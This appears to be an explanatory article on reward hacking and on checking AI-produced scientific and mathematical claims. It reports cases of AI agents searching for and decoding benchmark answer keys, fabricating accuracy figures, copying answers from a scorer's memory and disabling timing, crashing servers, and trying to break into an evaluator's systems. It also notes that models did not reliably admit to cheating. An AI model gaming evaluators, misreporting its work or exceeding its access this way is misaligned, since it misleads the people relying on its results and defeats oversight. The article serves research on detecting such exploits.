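# Reward hacking and the trustworthiness of AI-produced scientific results

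## What reward hacking is and how it can produce a false discovery

In 2024 researchers trained an AI agent on a task in NetHack, a dungeon-exploration computer game. The scoring program recorded that the agent had reached the Oracle, a character several levels down, in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. When the researchers looked at the games, they found that the agent had stayed on the first level, eaten a mold that causes hallucinations, and kept playing until one of the shape-shifting monsters beside it happened to look like the Oracle. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, along with 25 others from across machine learning.

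Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on a measure of success without achieving the goal its designers meant it to track. Such a measure is called a proxy because it stands in for the goal. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some common proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests for working code. An evaluator is the program, AI model or person that decides whether a result counts as a success. An exploit is a method that gets credit from an evaluator without doing the intended task.

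The NetHack task relied on two proxies. The researchers used reaching the Oracle as a proxy for playing well, since the trip down requires fighting, planning and staying alive. The program used an Oracle symbol on a neighbouring square as a proxy for reaching the Oracle, and eating the mold produced that symbol without the trip.

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The game NetHack provides an example. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. This happens so rarely that an agent rewarded only for winning would have no signal to learn from, so researchers usually train agents on the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over, making no progress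 towards the amulet. Research breakthroughs are also too rare to train on directly, so researchers have to reward something easier to count instead.

### Why search finds an evaluator's flaws

The mechanism is easy to follow in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of computer programs, and a language model rewrites some of the better ones to make new candidates. The evaluator, code that the user normally supplies, runs each candidate and returns a score. The highest-scoring candidates become the starting points for the next round.

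This loop selects candidates by score alone. A candidate can score high because its construction is good or because the evaluator is wrong about it, and the loop cannot distinguish the two cases. Once a candidate exploits an evaluator error, it outscores the legitimate ones, so its variants fill the next round and later rounds refine the exploit.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the effect is. Write

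score = true quality + evaluator error

and suppose that quality averages 50 across candidates with a standard deviation of 10, while the error averages zero, also with a standard deviation of 10 (both normally distributed, and independent of each other). For a candidate picked at random the expected error is zero. Now generate ten candidates and keep the top scorer. On average it scores 72, made up of 61 points of quality and 11 of error. With 1,000 candidates the winner scores about 96, but its quality is only about 73, and the other 23 points are error. The evaluator is no worse than before. Picking the maximum picks large errors along with high quality, and the resulting inflation is a selection effect: it comes from trying many versions and reporting the best.

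In that example the search is still worth running, because the winner's quality also rises. Exploits do more damage because their errors are rare and very large. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug worth 100 extra points. The chance that a batch contains such a candidate is 1% for a batch of ten and 63% for a batch of 1,000. When a batch does contain one, it wins easily with a score around 150, but its true quality is about 52. Without the bug, the search would have found a candidate with a true quality of 73. Running the same evaluator again will return the same 150, so only an evaluator without the bug will expose the error.

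Better search therefore finds exploits that weaker search missed. Earlier algorithms did not find the mold in the same NetHack task, and the researchers speculated that their agent found it because it explored more deeply. An evaluator that no search has exploited so far may still have flaws that a stronger search would find.

Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if no change of behaviour that raises the expected proxy score can lower the expected true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their two main theorems and corrects one. If the range of behaviours is continuous and large enough, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones equivalent to the true reward. Other unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of behaviours, leaving aside a degenerate case, so the theorems do not prove that reward hacking is unavoidable. The finite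 result is of little practical help, though, because it takes the true reward function as given, and people use proxies when they cannot write that function down.

### Exploits from training and exploits found during a task

An AI system can learn an exploit during training or devise one while doing a task. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many current models, each update strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model therefore learns to repeat exploits that worked, and it does so on new tasks too.

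*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how persistent such a habit is. The researchers trained a model against a proxy reward open to three families of exploit. When they blocked two of the families, the model's hacking concentrated on the third. They also tried 80 steps of training on the true reward, which suppressed the hacking rate to 3%. When they restored the flawed proxy, the model relearned the behaviour quickly, reaching a sustained rate of 25% within 22 steps, whereas the untrained model had needed 164.

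Other exploits require no training, only an agent with tools and a target. Rogero reports that in March 2026 Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and then searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts to recover and decode the answers and 16 failed ones. Most of AlphaEvolve's exploits are also of this kind, because they are in the programs that the search evolved for a particular evaluator.

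If a model learned to reward hack in training, the habit is likely to show up in its other work, so a reader should check that work for evidence about the new result. If an agent improvised the exploit, the traces are in the evaluator's code and in the transcript, which is the full record of the agent's actions, tool outputs and visible reasoning.

### Three routes to a false discovery

An AI system can produce a false discovery by exploiting an automatic evaluator, by persuading a human or AI reviewer, or by solving an easier problem than the one claimed. Real cases sometimes combine these, but each requires a different check.

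Automatic evaluators fail in ways that range from loose scoring rules to tampering. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose with no three in a line. One of its developers, Alex Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that over time FunSearch also returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, altered its inputs, and found the reference answer in memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Exploits of automatic evaluators also produced false speed records for GPU kernels, the small programs that run one operation on a graphics processor.

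An exploit can be well-formed mathematics. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for a ranking function, a quantity computed from a geometric object that should keep falling as a procedure simplifies the object. In the first few runs, some candidates "cheated" by reading a count of the components the procedure had created so far. That count tracks the procedure's steps but doesn't explain why the object gets simpler. The researchers removed such signals and made the ranking function memoryless.

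Laboratory equipment can be part of an evaluator too. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal, and obtained a circuit with a near-perfect score. But an oscilloscope showed no stable oscillation. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and those signals happened to hold steady over the two milliseconds that the scoring function sampled.

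Persuasion can mislead an AI reviewer as well as a human one. In 2024 Pourcel and colleagues built a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of covering as many combinations of skills as possible. In one experiment the writing model began adding comments to the top of simple scripts that falsely described them as requiring tree traversal or string manipulation. The labelling model copied these descriptions into its labels, so most categories filled up and the collection looked varied and sophisticated when it was neither. The team's remedy was to show the labelling model the code without the comments. The same precaution is sound for any reviewer who receives a result along with its producer's description of it.

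When an AI solves an easier problem than the intended one, the substitution is harder to notice, because everything the evaluator reports may be true. Georgiev and colleagues saw this when their code tested a condition only at separate points, though it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must stay positive on the whole interval from 0 to 1, but the evaluator checks it only at multiples of 0.001. The function 0.1 − sin²(1000πx) passes because it equals 0.1 at all of those points, even though it falls to −0.9 halfway between them.

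The same search loop also makes real discoveries, so a striking result is worth checking rather than dismissing. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians who ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23 of them and matched the best known solutions to another 36.

### Honest error, fraud and p-hacking

Exploits differ from honest errors mainly in the direction of their effect. An honest slip in a calculation is no more likely to raise a score than to lower it. Optimising against the score selects for errors that raise it, so readers should expect the errors that remain in a heavily optimised result to favour the claim.

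A person who commits fraud invents or alters evidence for a claim they know is false, but reward hacking often involves no invented evidence. The NetHack program did report success in 40% of attempts, and anyone who reran it would have got about the same figure. Reproducing a result is a good defence against fabricated data, but it does little to detect reward hacking if the same evaluator is used.

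P-hacking is the closest analogue to reward hacking. The p-value is a standard statistical measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. A researcher who p-hacks tries one analysis after another until the p-value drops below the usual threshold of 5%, then reports the analysis that worked. Twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist have a 64% chance of yielding at least one such "finding". As in reward hacking, the researcher is searching for a good score on a proxy, here the p-value. AI agents can p-hack too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a pair of case studies, seven of 11 respondents thought the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick, but the reviewers found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Some collaborators felt that settling too early on a negative result came close to reward hacking, while the study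 reserved the term for a paper that uses deception to get a high score for an unsupported result.

It is harder to tell whether an AI system means to cheat, and the evidence differs between systems. Dharna and colleagues say the NetHack agents that camped in the early levels did not know anyone objected to it and were maximising the feedback they had. Rogero finds many cases among the language models of 2026 that look deliberate, with explicit reasoning about how to fool the grader. But a reader can judge a result without knowing the system's intent. The function that dips below zero between test points is not positive, whether or not the system meant to cheat, and a finer test will show this. Intent matters when deciding how far to trust the system's next result and how hard to look for concealment.

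### Two early cases

Two examples from 2017 and 2018 involve systems so simple that the question of intent hardly comes up. One system fooled people, and the other passed a standard scientific test.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a way to train an agent without writing a scoring function. A person watches two short video clips of the agent and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a model of the goal to these choices, trains the agent against that model, and asks for more choices where it is least certain. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. On another task, a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and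 had little sense of depth. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge, which fixed this particular exploit.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance without human judges, using AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out data, images that the researchers kept out of training and used only for testing, the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931. Its AUC was only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

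The gap arose because the network could use the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861 on the combined test. The hospital could be identified from the X-rays themselves, partly through the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the source was correct for more than 99.9% of images from the two hospitals. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital is no use, its AUC fell to 0.805 and 0.733. It had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than its score of 0.931 suggested. Holding back test data had not helped, because the held-back images came from the same two hospitals and contained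 the same clue.

Zech and colleagues then varied the clue. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the researchers set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for the NIH, the score on the two hospitals' images rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score dropped to 0.641.

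Rogero counts this as reward hacking without reinforcement learning. A statistician might call it confounding, but it fits the definition of reward hacking because the model scored high on the measure without having the skill the measure was meant to track. The study's figures for Indiana are imprecise because that hospital contributed only 39 cases of pneumonia. The hospitals also labelled their images by different methods, which could account for part of the original gap. Labelling is a poor explanation for the results in the engineered groups, though, because each hospital's labels came from the same method throughout and the researchers changed only how common the disease was.

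## Estimate how likely the result is to be an exploit

A reader can estimate roughly how likely a result is to be genuine before examining it in detail. The estimate depends on how often AI systems genuinely succeed at this kind of task and how often they get credit through an exploit. An exploit rate of 3% matters little if agents genuinely succeed half the time, but if they genuinely succeed only 1% of the time, most reported successes are false.

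### The base-rate calculation

Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at a hard problem. Ten succeed genuinely, 30 get credit through an exploit, and the rest fail. The evaluator reports 40 successes, but only 25% of them are genuine.

Now suppose someone checks all 40 by a method that passes every genuine result and catches 90% of exploits. Three exploits survive, so 10 of the remaining 13 results are genuine, or 77%. A second check that independently catches 90% of the survivors leaves 0.3 exploits on average, which raises the genuine share to 97%. The general formula is

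genuine share = g / (g + e × m)

where g is the genuine success rate, e is the exploit rate and m is the fraction of exploits that the checks miss.

If exploits are ten times as common, 10 of 310 reported successes are genuine, and one good check only brings the share of genuine results back to 25%.

| Exploits per 1,000 attempts | No check | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks with the same blind spots |
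|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 77% | 97% | 77% |
| 300 | 3% | 25% | 77% | 25% |

A second check adds nothing if it misses the same exploits as the first. For example, two AI reviewers that read only the agent's own summary will both miss an exploit that the summary leaves out.

In practice, two checks often catch some, but not all, of the same exploits. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a small example. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, searched one set of runs for exploits by reading the runs with suspiciously high scores and by having an AI model monitor the transcripts. Together the two methods found five exploits. Reading the high-scoring runs missed two of them, the AI monitor missed one, and the number that both methods missed is unknown.

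A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic for many tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested AI monitors on transcripts in which the agent had definitely cheated. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles, but only 42–65% on bug fixes in large codebases. A single check that catches 65% would raise the genuine share from 25% to 49% in the example with 30 exploits, and from 3% to 9% in the example with 300.

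### Exploit rates that researchers have measured

Published exploit rates range from 0% to more than 80%, largely because the studies set different tasks and count different things. Anyone who uses one of these figures needs to know what it is a percentage of.

Some of the lowest cheating rates come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which searched its records of past tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and in 4.8% of runs on CVE-Bench. Some models looked up the Cybench answers online. On CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to exploit a particular software vulnerability, but some crashed the server instead. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, counts such solutions as cheating because they violate the evaluator's intent, whether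 or not the model understood that intent.

CAISI's figures are lower bounds. AI reviewers rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted only cases that averaged at least 5. The figures are also percentages of all runs, including failures, so they understate the share of successes that came from cheating. If a model had solved 20% of the CVE-Bench tasks, a rate of 4.8% would mean that nearly a quarter of its successes came from cheating.

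*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly, in workspaces that also offered shortcuts. One workspace contained a file of precomputed answers that the instructions never mentioned. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Averaged over all models and tasks, agents succeeded in 83.2% of runs and used an exploit in 6.5%, so at least 92% of the successes were free of detected exploits. If agents genuinely solved a problem in only 1% of runs, the same exploit rate would mean that 13% of apparent successes were genuine.

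The data can also contain shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) asked seven agents to raise a prediction score on a public test set, then measured the finished method on held-out data. In one task, many rows shared a source, such as a single user, and the same sources appeared in both the training data and the public test set. An agent could therefore look up a source's average value without learning to predict anything. This raised the public score but was useless on the held-out data, where every source was new.

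The agents reward hacked in 57.1% of runs overall, and in 54.0% of the runs whose instructions warned against such shortcuts. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated sources. It was only 16.3% on a task whose labels were random coin flips, but every claimed improvement in prediction on that task was false, because random labels can't be predicted.

Zhong and colleagues altered the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, and told agents to follow the instructions. Any pass was therefore an exploit. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of altered tasks based on SWE-bench, which consists of real software bugs, and 2.9% of a matching set based on LiveCodeBench, which consists of short puzzles. These rates would badly overstate cheating on ordinary work, but they are more relevant to an open research problem, where the target may be unattainable and nobody can tell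 the agent so.

On long tasks, agents can cheat often enough to make the measured results unreliable. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on early tasks from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Some of those exploits may have failed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the broader finding that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or to appear to have finished it.

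A month later METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

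Some false successes involve no trick. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Held-out tests combined the features as a real user would, without adding new requirements. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and Zhao and colleagues measured reward hacking by how much the pass rate dropped on the held-out tests.

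Deliberate exploits were rare. In one, an agent asked to write a compiler instead stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

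More often, the agents wrote each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Zhao and colleagues do not consider such failures deliberate. Whether they are deliberate makes little difference to someone deciding whether the software works, but it matters when comparing SpecBench with studies that count only attempts to get around a task.

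### Why the type and difficulty of a task matter

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found exploits under ordinary instructions in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of runs on narrow programming tasks.

Exploits are also more likely when the task is harder. Thaman gave the models harder versions of the same tasks, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits and added decoys, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls (single actions such as running a command), up from 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too small to be statistically significant by itself, but the pattern across the models was significant.

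According to Thaman, agents turn to an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution. Results from the other benchmarks mostly fit this explanation. In BaitBench, the hacking rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the real pattern easier to learn. The task with repeated sources was an exception, because looking up the source remained the easiest way to get a high score. In SpecBench, the largest gap between visible and held-out test scores was 21 percentage points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000 lines. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

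An agent's ability to check its own work may matter too. Thaman linked tasks into chains where each step depended on earlier ones, and exploit rates jumped when the chains reached five steps. The fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not verify itself.

A reported success is therefore less likely to be genuine on harder problems, because genuine successes become rarer and exploits become more common. Suppose agents genuinely solve 10% of the problems in some area and exploit the evaluator on 3%. Then 77% of reported successes are genuine. If a harder set of problems cuts genuine successes to 1% and raises exploits to 5%, only 17% of reported successes are genuine. So a system's good record on routine problems is weak evidence that its first solution to a famous problem is genuine.

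*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an extreme case of this. Staff had misconfigured a cybersecurity task, which made it impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

### Whether more capable models do it more often

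The evidence conflicts. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that reward hacking rose steeply across successive versions of Claude Opus. Jain, who works at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, reran bug-fixing benchmarks with the internet restricted and each project's history removed, so that agents could not easily look up the published fix. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions lowered the score of Opus 4.6 by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 by 4.3 points and Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points, each at its highest setting. They narrowed Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from about 15 points to 6.

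OpenAI's models showed no such rise. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. Cursor made these measurements itself, but they don't favor its own model, Composer 2.5, which had the largest drop in the study, 20.7 points on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark.

Jain's most quoted figure is that an AI auditor judged 63% of Opus 4.8's successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro to be retrieved rather than worked out. Yet the restrictions lowered the model's score only from 87.1% to 73.0%, so it could evidently have solved most of those bugs without looking up the answer. A retrieved answer is therefore not evidence either way about whether the model could have solved the problem itself.

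Zhong and colleagues also found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. In SpecBench, by contrast, stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests. AISI saw no clear trend on its cybersecurity tests, although every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. According to CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating*, AISI tested three versions of GPT-5 and two of Claude, which is a small sample for finding a trend.

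The results conflict partly because the studies count different things, and both can be correct. SpecBench's measure includes software that fails because the agent lacked the skill to make the parts work together, which happens more often with weaker models. Finding the published fix or tricking a test takes skill, so stronger models have more opportunities to do either.

Training explains some of the remaining variation in exploit rates. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The exploit rate rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170% of its starting value. Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested had a higher rate at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars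 overlapped for three of them. Developers can also lower the rate, which may be why the exceptions in these studies tend to come from the same companies.

A model's exploit rate on one kind of task does not reliably predict its rate on another. Claude models had the lowest exploit rates in both Thaman's benchmark and the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in BaitBench, at 76.1%. Although the comparison is imperfect because the model versions differ, it is a good reason to look for a model's record on similar work and give little weight to a general ranking.

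All of these rates count only detected exploits, so if the rate falls in a future model, that model may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour was reassuring in one respect, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such behaviour, and that a sharp drop in later models could be a cause for concern.

### Features that should raise or lower suspicion

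Readers rarely have a measured exploit rate for a particular result to use in the formula, so they have to start with a rough guess and adjust it according to how the work was done.

**A visible score.** An agent that can see its score can keep trying things until the number rises, and one that can read the scoring code can look for bugs in it. When METR tested o3 in 2025, it found reward hacking more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench tasks as on HCAST tasks. It suggested this was because the model could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, successful cheating fell almost to zero.

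**The agent may have graded itself.** One of Thaman's tasks asked agents to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the code that would check its submission and worked out that the code never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. Suspicion should be lower if someone else computed the reported number, using data and code that the agent could not change. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute, because AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating and described their behavior as wrong less than half the time.

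**A score far above earlier work makes an exploit more likely.** Exploits often score far higher than honest work can, and METR used unusually high scores to decide which runs to inspect. In one of those runs, o3 wrote a GPU program that seemed to run almost infinitely fast because it had copied the answer from the scoring system's memory and disabled part of the timing. A sudden jump over the same system's earlier attempts is also suspicious, as with the compiler that went from 53% to 97%. But METR's filter also flagged many honest runs, and it can't work on a pass-or-fail test, where an exploit and an honest solution get the same score. A large margin is a reason to check a result sooner and more thoroughly, but a result with a modest margin can also be an exploit.

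**Some answers are easy to check.** If an AI system reports the factors of a large number, anyone can check them by multiplying. Such a check misses almost no exploits, so the base rate hardly matters. Even with 300 exploits for every 10 genuine successes, if the check misses one exploit in 1,000, 97% of the results that pass are genuine. METR's *Progress Report* gives another reason for confidence, that agents do their best work where progress is easy to verify. However, the check has to cover the whole claim. A test suite is also easy to run, but the table of stored answers passed 97% of one even though it wasn't a compiler.

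## Check what was claimed, and whether it is new

A correct proof can still support a false announcement. The system may have proved something easier than the problem it was given, or someone may have published the same proof decades ago. Four steps catch most such cases:

1. Write the claim as one exact sentence, with every condition in it and a verb that fits, such as "proved", "improved" or "found in a published paper".
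2. Find where the problem first appeared and compare that wording with the claim.
3. Look for a trivial reading. Try zero, one and the empty set, and make sure that at least one example satisfies all the assumptions.
4. Search for earlier solutions, including ones under other names or inside more general theorems.

A Google DeepMind project shows how many correct answers these steps can remove. In December 2025 the team ran a research agent, Aletheia, on 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. All 700 had the label "open" on a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the count at each stage:

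| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker passed | 212 |
| Answers clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 5 |

Anyone who had checked only for correctness would have announced 63 solved problems. The team spent the most time on the last steps, which were finding out whether solutions had already been published and whether they answered the intended question. At one point it had counted nine new solutions instead of five. The proportions come from a list with many neglected problems and from a system that newer ones outperform, so they are a poor guide to what to expect with a famous conjecture whose wording specialists know well.

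### Write down exactly what the system did

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made partial progress on another 11. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces the claim to the mathematician Mark Sellke, who had written more carefully that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Bloom called Weil's version "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. Weil's post is now gone, according to The Decoder.

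The confusion came from the word "open". Feng and colleagues explain that on Bloom's site it means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. An exact claim would have been, "GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that Bloom's website listed as open." That is useful, and good evidence that GPT-5 could search the literature, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 could solve the problems.

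The sentence should also separate full solutions from partial ones. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of them, about 234, and special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, a rate of repair that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

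### How one missing condition makes a problem easy

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. Without the word "positive", the statement is false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A system given the altered statement could validly refute it in one line.

This slip is easy to make in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so anyone who writes "for all natural numbers x, y and z" without excluding zero has written the false version.

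A theorem is also trivially true if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from them. For example, a theorem might assume that n is both greater than 5 and less than 3. Rute (2025) warns in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that a few inconsistent variables placed before a theorem are enough to make a worthless proof look believable.

Problem 124 on Bloom's site is a real example. It starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of entries from a list of each base's powers, with each entry used at most once.

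Everything depends on whether the list includes the number 1, which is the zeroth power of every base. If it does, the list for 3, 4 and 7 begins

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

A known theorem, Brown's criterion, then settles the question. If a list in increasing order starts with 1, and no later entry exceeds the sum of all the entries before it by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For example, the entries before 16 add up to 26, so 16 is within the limit of 27. Before any entry s, the powers of a base d add up to at least (s − 1)/(d − 1). The condition on the fractions guarantees that these amounts, added over all the bases, come to at least s − 1, as Brown's criterion requires.

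This argument fails without the 1s. The list then starts 3, 4, 7, so no sum gives 1, 2 or 5, and Brown's criterion doesn't apply. The bases also need to have no common factor, because powers of even bases, for example, add up only to even numbers. Burr, Erdős and colleagues posed this harder version, in which the powers start at the first or some later one, in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). In two problem collections from 1997, Erdős asked about the version that includes the 1s.

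In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave Erdős Problem 124 to the company's AI system, Aristotle, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours. In a Lean community discussion (Nguyễn, 2025, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked people to check, before getting excited, whether the formal statement matched Erdős's problem and whether the literature already contained a solution.

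Bloom replied that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that the question was the easier of two versions and about as hard as a competition problem. The "30 years" it had been open meant little, since Bloom doubted that anyone had seriously tried it. Bloom also speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in a library of formal conjectures, now lists the two versions separately and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with the easier one.

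Alexeev had described the formal statement as faithful to the one on Bloom's site. The mismatch was between Erdős's 1997 wording and the 1996 paper, so only someone who read that paper could have found it.

Sometimes the original source is wrong too. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Problem 75, which the website had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then told them that Erdős's wording in that paper was flawed. But most of the 50 correct but irrelevant answers arose because Aletheia had not received the site's definitions, so it often chose another valid meaning of a technical term.

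### What a formal proof settles

A Lean proof shows that a particular formal statement is true, barring flaws in the checking software. Rute describes tools that stop a system from quietly changing that statement. Someone trustworthy writes the target theorem in a "challenge file" with the proof left blank, and the tool checks that the submitted proof proves that theorem. This works only if the challenge file states the theorem correctly, and Rute notes that the person writing it can get the statement wrong too.

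A reader who doesn't know Lean can still ask who wrote the formal statement and whether an expert outside the project has compared it with the original problem. In OpenAI's October 2026 release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The certified proofs were sound, but the claim that they solved the original problems was still partly unchecked.

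### Search for an earlier solution

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 by GPT-5.2. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human had. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked other users to put more effort into searching the literature.

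Other solutions were hidden in places that a search by problem name would not reach. Feng and colleagues give several examples:

- An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, and its authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem.
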